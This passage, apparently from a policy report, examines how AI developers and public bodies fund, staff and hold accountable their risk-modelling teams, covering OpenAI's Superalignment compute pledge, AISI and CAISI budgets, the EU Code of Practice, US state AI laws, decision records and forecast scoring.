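A flat budget has the same effect more slowly and without an announced cut. If pay rises by 3% a year and the total stays at £3.0m, salaries will cost about £226,000 more after four years, which is over half the money for panels.

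### The computing OpenAI pledged to Superalignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company closed in May 2024, is the best-documented case of an AI safety team running short of computing power. It was not a risk-modelling team, but a risk-modelling team inside a developer would compete for the same chips.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised superalignment work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The new team was OpenAI's main bet, but the company also expected many other teams to contribute.

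Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI never kept the promise, citing six people familiar with the work of its Superalignment team. They said the team, which had about 25 members at the end, got its computing from the company's ordinary budget, and OpenAI reassessed that budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

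The promise was vague enough that OpenAI might dispute having broken it. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% in each of four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three and most of the total in the last. OpenAI later described the promise as one to AI safety in general. Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report from April 2026 that the team received only about 1–2% of the computing, on the oldest hardware, but even this percentage depends on which total is used. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing in July 2023 and 300 a year later (invented figures), five units would be 5% of the first amount but under 2% of the second.

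On the most generous reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because they show that the team lacked computing power it said it needed, whatever the percentage was. Most of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and then stopped coming to work. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start.

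A modelling team should ask for its computing time in hours per quarter on a named type of chip, with a start date. The agreement should also name the person who can refuse a request and someone outside research who hears about every refusal.

### Who gains influence under each funding route

This comparison rests mostly on argument, though the public bodies below provide some examples.

| Funding route | Who gains influence | How it fails |
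|---|---|---|
| Yearly allocation from the host | The executive or official who sets the host's budget | The team softens its findings when the next allocation is close |
| Multi-year settlement | The same people, but mainly while they negotiate it | Costs rise and AI changes while the sum stays fixed |
| Budget approved by the board or parliament | Directors or legislators | Approval comes late, or the host doesn't spend the money |
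| Industry levy | Whoever sets the rate, and any company big enough to threaten to leave | A few developers pay most of it |
| Philanthropic grants | Donors, mainly through their choice of subjects | The grant ends and nobody maintains the risk models |

Whether a levy gives developers control over the team depends on who sets the total. American nuclear operators pay most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs through fees, but Congress decides how much the commission may spend, so an operator can't punish it by paying less. A levy on AI developers would have fewer payers. If three companies shared the £3.0m equally and one left the country, the other two would each have to pay 50% more or the team would lose £1.0m.

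Donors rarely need to interfere with a particular finding, because they have already chosen what the team studies. A foundation that cares about engineered pandemics might pay generously for pandemic models but nothing for models of ransomware attacks. A donor that owns shares in an AI developer also has some of the same interests as the developer.

Developers can also help fund a public institute without paying for its core work. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6m to a research programme run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests OpenAI's models. That was about a fifth of the programme's total fund of more than £27m. The money supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Losing it would not stop AISI's testing, but the pledge gives AISI's leaders one more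 reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will depend more heavily on companies. The government has set aside £100m for it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have promised another £200m in credits for their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. Credits are worth less to the lab than cash because it can't use them to pay a biologist or test another company's model. They probably cost the companies less than £200m to provide. If the lab had to estimate how much those models help someone make a weapon, it would be assessing the companies that give it credits.

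### The budgets of public AI bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a multi-year funding settlement. In October 2025 its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66m in 2025–26 and then £60m a year until 2029–30. DSIT said this would maintain AISI's current operations, but it is a 9% cut followed by three years with no increase for inflation. The money doesn't have to cover all of AISI's computing, because AISI has priority access to more than £1.5bn of publicly funded computing.

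The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed the longer settlement because it made planning easier. But DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the power to take money from work that was "not delivering the outcomes expected". A minister embarrassed by a forecast could argue that the team's work fits that description. DSIT lasted less than nine months after publishing the plan, so AISI has to rely on other departments to honour it.

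AISI's planned funding rose in October 2026, when the government announced an additional £120m, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is half the size of the four-year settlement. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have £100m a year. The increase followed months of alarming incidents, so AISI's staff may have learned that bad news leads to more funding. The people who validate its risk models should bear that in mind.

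techUK's *Budget Bytes* says that techUK, a trade association for technology companies, had asked for AISI to get more money. Companies may simply value good public testing. Still, AISI would miss this support if its findings began to cost techUK's members sales.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10m in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years. A bill before Congress would provide $20m a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100m, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed an amendment for the larger sum but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

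Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated in July 2026 that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The budget figures suggest an even wider funding gap, since AISI's £60m is about $80m. Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, which a larger budget would not have prevented.

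When the European Commission set up the EU AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. Only one of the five original units dealt with AI safety, while the others did work such as promoting robotics and innovation. Far fewer people were therefore available to assess risks from the most capable models, and fewer still for risk modelling. The budgets of AISI and CAISI are also larger than their spending on risk modelling, because they cover testing and other research too.

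### What happens to money after legislators approve it

The Treasury funds the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), though its ministers often dislike the OBR's forecasts. The OBR has multi-year funding and a separate line in the Treasury's spending plans, so Parliament can notice a cut. Its small size may also protect it. The OBR costs only a few million pounds a year, so cutting its budget would save the Treasury very little and make it look vindictive. It would be easier to justify cutting a £60m institute to save money.

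The president's budget request for the 2027 financial year would merge funding for the US Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics (CFA) with that of two other data programmes, according to NACCHO (2026), an association of local health departments. This could make the CFA's own funding harder to see. The CDC, its parent agency, lists combined funding of $230m in 2025, $215m in 2026 and $280m in the 2027 request. The total would rise by 30% from 2026 to 2027, but the CFA's share could still fall. In a letter published by ADLM, an association for laboratory medicine, health groups asked Congress for $100m for the CFA alone and $395m for the other two programmes.

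Having its own budget figure gives a programme some protection. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats any item with its own dollar amount in a spending law or committee report as a distinct programme. Agencies have to justify in detail any plan to move money away from such an item, and they have to file a spending plan within 45 days of the law's enactment. If the CFA shared one amount with two other programmes, its managers could probably shrink it without explaining the cut to Congress. CAISI faces a similar risk inside a much larger parent agency. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of a draft bill, lists $1.1bn for the parent agency and no figure for CAISI.

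Yearly approval also causes delays. Congress had not passed any of its regular spending bills when the 2027 financial year began on 1 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. A stopgap law funded military construction, mostly at the previous year's level, until 11 December. A modelling team funded only until then would hesitate to book a panel for January.

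A team can also have approved funding but few staff. The CDC has about 50 fully funded programmes with few staff, according to a union analysis in The Pulse of NH's *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts*. Some of the experts are on paid leave and are not allowed to work while courts consider the job cuts, but their salaries still count as spending. Associated Press' *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026) reports that Democrats consider this illegal, while the health department told ABC News that the CDC was hiring strategically and continued to meet its critical responsibilities. The union's examples include smoking, epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease, not outbreak forecasting, but the same could happen to a modelling team if a legislature protected only its money.

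### Pay, shares and job moves

Governments struggle to match developers' pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. The invented team spends £150,000 per person, including pensions and taxes. If a developer's packages cost £450,000 each, matching them for all twelve staff would cost another £3.6m a year, more than the team's whole budget. A public body can offer interesting work, access to secret information and some influence over policy, but it will still lose people. New public bodies also compete with one another for staff. The 2026 Budget gave £40m to a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit will probably want to hire some of AISI's staff.

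In-house modellers are well paid, but often partly in company shares. If a modeller owns shares worth £600,000 and delaying a launch would lower the share price by 5% (invented figures), a risk estimate just above the threshold that delays the launch would cost that modeller £30,000. Shares also give staff a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but launches happen several times a year, catastrophes are very rare, and most of the harm from one would fall on people who own no shares.

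Shares can also keep former staff quiet. In 2024 Kahn reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares (those they had already earned) if they criticised the company in public. Altman said he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing it. Some of Kahn's sources still stayed anonymous because they feared losing their shares. A modeller who expects to leave one day has to consider the risk of losing shares while still writing estimates.

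People also move between developers and public bodies, which spreads knowledge that neither side would publish. Jade Leung, one of AISI's leaders, once led OpenAI's governance team. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. They presumably know which questions developers prefer to avoid. But a junior tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. Kratsios wants CAISI to hire talented people for "tours of duty", which would help with pay but would leave many staff expecting to return to industry soon.

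People can also lose a post because of where they used to work. Fortune (2024) reported that Collin Burns was among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI, and he later worked at Anthropic. In April 2026 the White House removed him as CAISI's head four days after he started. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Excluding everyone who has worked at a developer would remove the suspicion of bias, but it would also exclude much of the available expertise.

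### Safeguards and what they cost

The cheapest safeguard for the hypothetical team is to keep the money for panels and computing separate from the money for salaries, so that a manager can't take from one to protect the other. After a 20% cut, the host would then have to dismiss people or openly decide to gather less evidence. If it took the whole £0.6m from salaries, four of the twelve staff would go, which is why some hosts will dislike the rule.

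A year's notice of any cut would let the team finish its current risk models and weaken the link between an unwelcome finding and the next budget. The host would spend up to £0.6m more than it wanted that year. It could also promise its board, or a parliamentary committee, an explanation of any cut made within six months of a finding that delayed a launch. This makes it harder to cut a team that does poor work, so the board should have validation reports to tell poor work from unwelcome findings.

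Reserved computing will sometimes go unused. A developer can reduce the waste by lending spare hours to product teams, provided the modellers can take them back within a day. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to give the people responsible for managing risk suitable resources, including computing, but a developer still has to decide how many hours to reserve.

In-house modellers could receive cash instead of new shares and sell the shares they already hold on a fixed schedule. A company with a rising share price would have to pay a lot of cash to make this attractive, and a start-up may not have it. At the least, the company should promise in writing never to take back vested shares because someone disclosed a risk through an agreed channel.

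A public body can stop staff from working on a developer that has offered them a job, which costs little if colleagues can take over. A paid break before they join the developer costs more. If three of the twelve left each year and each received six months' pay, this would cost £225,000, or 7.5% of the budget. Requiring a break would also put off some applicants, so it makes most sense for senior staff and those who have recently assessed the company they want to join.

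### Signs of pressure

Unfilled posts are the easiest sign for outsiders to spot. The union counted 147 CDC job adverts between January and 10 September 2026, and 95 new hires by the end of July, which replaced only about one in six of the staff the agency had lost. A modelling team should publish how many of its posts are empty and for how long, and count people on enforced leave as absent.

A rise in the share of the budget spent on staff is also a useful warning. In the worked example, it goes from 60% to 75% after the cut without dismissals. Old evidence can indicate the same problem. If the newest expert judgement behind an estimate is two years old, the panels have probably stopped, even if they are still in the budget.

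A developer that logs the modellers' requests for data can also log requests for computing, both theirs and those from product teams, and note the type of chip each team received. If the modellers usually wait longer than product teams, the company is giving them lower priority, whatever it has pledged. Refusals matter more when they cluster around launches. The log should also show requests that the modellers withdrew, because people who expect a refusal eventually stop asking.

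## Holding the team and its users to account

If a release goes wrong, a log of refused computing requests may help explain why the estimate was weak, but not who is responsible for the release. The modellers should be responsible for the quality of their estimate, and the risk owner for their own use of it.

### Who answers for what

A team that gives an attack a 5% chance of success hasn't made a mistake just because the attack succeeds. The team should have to explain a range that was too narrow, a scenario it dropped without telling anyone, or an estimate that arrived after the decision. The risk owner should have to say whether they read the estimate, what they chose to do, and why.

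Blame is hard to place when one person both signs off the risk estimate and decides on the release. Suppose the head of research does both, and the hospital estimate shows an added loss of £280m, above the £250m threshold. A separate risk owner who wanted to launch would have to defend exceeding the threshold in writing. The head of research can instead settle on a 4.5% chance of success, which lowers the estimated loss to exactly £250m, without overruling anybody. After an attack, the head of research can say that the release was within the threshold and that all estimates are uncertain.

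The problem is different if nobody is named. Suppose a committee approves the release, knowing that the estimate leaves out attacks on suppliers. The modellers assume that the committee allowed for the gap, while the committee assumes that the modellers would have objected if it mattered. Each group can later blame the other, perhaps sincerely.

Modellers can also take the blame for decisions they didn't make. In 2020 British ministers often said they were "following the science" on Covid-19, which made it sound as if the scientists had chosen the policy.

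The British government has a procedure for separating advice on spending from the decision to spend. The top official in a department answers personally to Parliament for its money. If a minister proposes spending that the official considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the official asks for a written direction. The minister then takes responsibility, and the department normally publishes the direction. A risk owner who wants to go ahead despite the modellers' estimate could sign a similar direction.

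### The EU Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed rules on these duties. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to model each large-scale risk from their most advanced models and to estimate its probability and severity. They choose their own risk limits, but they must set them in advance, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. A developer with separate specialists for hacking and biology therefore needs someone to judge the overall risk.

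The Code leaves the form of the estimate open, so the estimate can be a probability distribution or just a word such as "moderate", which is much harder to check later.

The rules on responsibility bear directly on where to place the modellers. A signatory has to define four jobs clearly, and it counts as having done so if it assigns them like this:

| Job | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
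| Owning the risk | Executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring, which includes carrying out risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or product development |
| Giving the board assurance that the system works | A head of internal audit or similar |

OpenAI has signed the Code. Its risk assessors seemed to report up to the chief research officer after the July reorganisation. If they still do, OpenAI doesn't fit this pattern unless another executive is formally responsible for the assessments. That alone would not breach the Code, because a signatory can allocate the jobs in other ways, but OpenAI would have to show that its arrangement was clear and suitable.

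The Code also makes senior management responsible for checking that these people have the resources they need, but leaves the amounts to the developer.

In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list. Developers that haven't signed still have to comply with the AI Act, but they can show compliance in another way.

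### The American state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall only on those with yearly revenue above $500m. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices that ensure they follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally.

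SB 53 doesn't require a numerical estimate, a named risk owner or a modelling team. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, from a single incident. Hacking counts only if the AI system acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's or user's control. If criminals directed an AI system's attack on a hospital, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, so a developer could comply with SB 53 without modelling the hospital example.

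A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1m per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company covered. The maximum was $10m until late in the bill's passage, according to a California Legislature analysis. The fine also gives developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same framework and release reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3m each. Developers must also give the state three named contacts, but this doesn't identify the risk owner, because the contacts need not have any say over a release.

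The RAISE Act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, organisation or factor was responsible for the harm. That is fair, since criminals' attacks cause some harms. But it gives developers another reason to record, before anything goes wrong, who decided what internally.

Neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks, as the law firm Akerman points out. An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them.

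Illinois added such audits in July 2026. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that preceded the final act, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses whether the developer has named senior people to carry out its framework and given them enough power to do it. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

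An auditor could therefore find that the modellers' manager had no authority to delay a launch. Like an internal auditor, they would not need to re-estimate the 4.8% figure.

### The White House accord and what is in force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory could still choose an auditor who never looks at a risk model. The accord's main value may be that a board member can ask why the company hasn't done what its chief executive agreed to.

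On the timetables in these texts, this is how things stand in December 2026:

| Rules | Status | What they leave to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 | Its risk limits, whether to use numbers, and the size of the team |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Whether to have modellers, whom they report to, and who owns the risk |
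| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California |
| Illinois's act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start a year later | The content of its framework and its choice of auditor |
| White House accord | Signed, but unenforceable | Almost everything, including whether to comply |

ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the date enforcement starts in Europe. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the date for New York, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the two-stage start in Illinois.

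Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will operate in all three states. That standard is low for risk modelling, and a developer that wants to know who is accountable for a release has to do more than any of these laws requires.

### The decision record

The most useful addition is probably a short record of each important decision, written before the company acts on it. This one continues the hospital example, with invented figures for a more limited release:

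| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimate | A full release would add £280m a year to expected losses. A release to 200 vetted security firms would add £40m. |
| Range | £100m to £600m for the full release, and £15m to £85m for the limited one. Neither includes attacks on suppliers. |
| Dissent | One modeller expects criminals to steal a customer's login within weeks, and would wait for better account security. |
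| Decision | The chief product officer approves the limited release for 60 days. |
| Reasons for any departure | The checkers wanted to wait a month for a trial of how quickly hospitals notice attacks. The chief product officer is going ahead because even the highest estimate for the limited release is below £250m. |
| Review date | Day 60, or within two days of a stolen login. |

The head of modelling signs the first two entries and the risk owner signs the last three. The dissenting modeller writes the third entry, because a manager's summary could reduce the objection to "some concerns about account security". Nobody edits the record afterwards, though anyone can add a dated correction.

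Suppose criminals steal a login on day 20 and use it to attack a hospital a week later. The modeller had predicted this, so investigators should first find out whether the chief product officer held the promised review. If not, the failure is the chief product officer's. If the criminals instead got in through a supplier, the record shows that both sides knew about the gap and went ahead anyway. If they used a method that appears nowhere in the team's work, investigators should start with the modellers and ask whether they had a good reason to miss it.

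Some of this is already compulsory for signatories of the EU Code. Their reports to the EU AI Office must justify why the risks are acceptable, describe how the company decided to go ahead, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The reports don't have to include internal dissent.

Under the Code, a signatory whose model exceeds its own risk limit must also reduce the risk before release, even if it has recorded a good reason for releasing the model as it is. A company under pressure may raise the limit instead, which is harder to spot if the record contains only the new one. The record should therefore give the limit that applied when the modellers started work. California requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, so the two documents can be compared.

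A decision record can become a formality. If a year's records contain no dissent, people have probably learned not to write it down. Missed reviews are another bad sign. So are departures from the modellers' analysis that always favour an earlier launch, since a risk owner who was weighing the evidence would sometimes be more cautious than the modellers.

### Scoring the forecasts

Decision records show whether people did their jobs at the time. A developer can also check whether the modellers' forecasts of AI capabilities were right.

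The usual method is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

A lower score is better. If the team gave a 70% chance that some AI system would complete every Cybench exercise by the end of the year, its forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if one does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none does.

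A single score is very weak evidence of the team's accuracy, so the developer averages many. Suppose the team gives ten events a 20% chance each, and five of them happen. The five that happen score 0.64 each and the other five score 0.04 each, so the average is 0.34. Someone who knew nothing about the events would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. If only two of the ten had happened, as the team expected, its average would have been 0.16.

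The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts on average. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect to score 0.16 by saying so, and 0.17 by saying 10% to please a manager. A bonus for launching on time could easily outweigh such a small penalty. Scoring is therefore better at revealing a habit of low forecasts over several years than at preventing one.

A team can also improve its score by choosing easy questions, so somebody else should pick at least some of them and compare the team's results with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's rate of progress will continue. Ten forecasts that depend on the same new model shouldn't count as ten separate tests, because one surprise could make them all wrong.

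The developer may change its safeguards after the team makes a forecast, so the team can state the assumption behind it, such as "if we release the system with the current safeguards". If the safeguards change, nobody scores that forecast.

Signatories of the EU Code already have to make forecasts that could be scored. For each risk where they use tiers of danger, they estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier they have reached, and can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities. Their safety margins must also allow for uncertainties in the assessments, and Samwald and colleagues give "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. A developer can't say much about that accuracy unless someone has kept its old forecasts.

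### Why catastrophes need indirect scoring

For rare catastrophes, the Brier score can favour a modeller who dismisses the risk over one who estimates it correctly. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year. One modeller forecasts 1% every year and another forecasts zero. In any year without a catastrophe, the first scores 0.0001 and the second scores 0, which is perfect. There is about a 90% chance that no catastrophe will occur in ten years, in which case the second modeller will still be ahead. A company that based bonuses on these scores would give its modellers an incentive to dismiss catastrophic risks.

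The developer can score parts of the risk model instead. In the hospital example, the team could forecast how many attacks the police will record next year, how well the next AI system will do in a hacking test, and how many hospitals will notice a simulated attack within a day. It could also forecast the number of near misses of each kind, and compare this method with the nuclear regulator's approach to accident precursors. If the team forecast 20 attacks and the police recorded 60, its estimate of total harm probably needs to change too.

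Good scores on these questions should not exempt anyone from an independent check, since the model may still omit a scenario.

### Publishing the reasoning

Anthropic's Risk Reports are fairly close to a public version of the decision record. They set out the company's argument that the risks from its models are acceptable, so readers can disagree with a particular step instead of just the conclusion. Where the argument relies on private evidence, readers mostly have to trust METR's reviews.

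The same people shouldn't have final say over both the estimate and the decision in a risk report. If Anthropic published its experts' own estimate alongside the executives' reasons for going ahead, readers could see any mismatch between them.

Some material should stay secret. In the hospital example, the developer could publish the £280m estimate, its range and the decision, but withhold the finding that hospitals are slow to notice one kind of attack. Under California's law, a developer can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. New York and Illinois have almost the same rule.

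The trade secrets exception is the easiest to abuse. A developer might reasonably use it to protect a training method, but it is hard to see how a competitor would benefit from knowing that the second panel's highest estimate was £600m. If a developer redacts the range of estimates but leaves in pages about its safety culture, security is probably not the reason.

Signatories of the EU Code must give the AI Office a full report by the time they put a model on the market, with no redactions unless national security law requires them. They can sometimes take up to 15 more working days if they provide an interim version. The office can compare the report with what the company told the public, but it has few staff for this work.

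### Protecting people who disagree

A modeller who can't persuade the risk owner should be able to take the disagreement to the board's risk committee without permission. Modellers will also find it easier to write a dissent in the decision record if they know that the directors may read it. To spare the committee minor disputes, this right could apply only when the disagreement would move the estimate across a risk threshold.

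SB 53 gives some legal protection to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious incidents, which should include most risk modellers at a developer. The company can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

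Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. Whoever uses it gets a monthly update, and officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them. A quarterly schedule is too slow when a release is days away. Anonymity may also offer little protection if only three people knew about the altered estimate.

The law doesn't cover everyone or every disagreement. Legislators removed contractors from its protections late in the bill's passage, so an outside expert on an elicitation panel would probably not qualify. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or independent researchers, which matters in disputes like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals.

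A modeller whose manager changed an estimate from 5% to 4% might not qualify either, because a doubtful change isn't necessarily a specific danger. If the developer then publishes the lower estimate, the modeller may have a stronger case, since SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the law overall but welcomed the internal channel and the duty to remind employees of their rights.

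Illinois's act also protects whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but New York's has no section on them. The EU Code's signs of a healthy risk culture include the absence of retaliation and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A developer could run such a survey every six months and pay most attention to the modellers' answers in the weeks after a disputed launch.

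### Whether publication makes modellers cautious

People may write less in their work if they know that outsiders will read it. Some evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, which agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals. Central bankers are not risk modellers, and other changes in the 1990s may have contributed, but the finding is a good reason not to publish everything said in meetings. A developer could publish the final estimate, its range and any dissent that the dissenter wants on the record, and keep the earlier discussion private.

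Caution can also make estimates vague. A team that is afraid of being wrong in public might replace "5%, with a range from 3% to 8%" with "moderate". That would satisfy the EU Code but tell the risk owner much less. If only a company's published estimates change from numbers to words, readers lose information but the decision isn't harmed. It is worse if the internal estimates become vague too.

The fear of lawsuits is reasonable. If the developer published its £280m estimate, released the system anyway, and a hospital then lost £500m in an attack, the hospital's lawyers would present the estimate as proof that the company knew the danger. Keeping the estimate private wouldn't solve the problem, because a court could probably order the company to hand it over. The company's safest legal course might be never to make the estimate, which would be the worst result for everyone else.

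This is why some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for developers that disclose risks. SB 53 contains a small one, under which a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk doesn't break its rules if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A modeller who honestly estimates 4% therefore need not fear a fine under this rule just because 8% turns out to be closer. But SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so the hospital could still sue for negligence.

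A wider safe harbour could stop courts from using an honest estimate as evidence against the company that made it. But a hospital with a good case might then lose its best evidence, and a company could publish alarming estimates and carry on as before. A better rule would protect the modellers' estimate but not the owner's decision. The company would not be liable for estimating £280m, even if it did so imperfectly, but could still be liable for releasing the system without adequate safeguards once it had the estimate. Lawmakers would have to draft this carefully, because a hospital would struggle to show that a decision was reckless without mentioning what the company knew.
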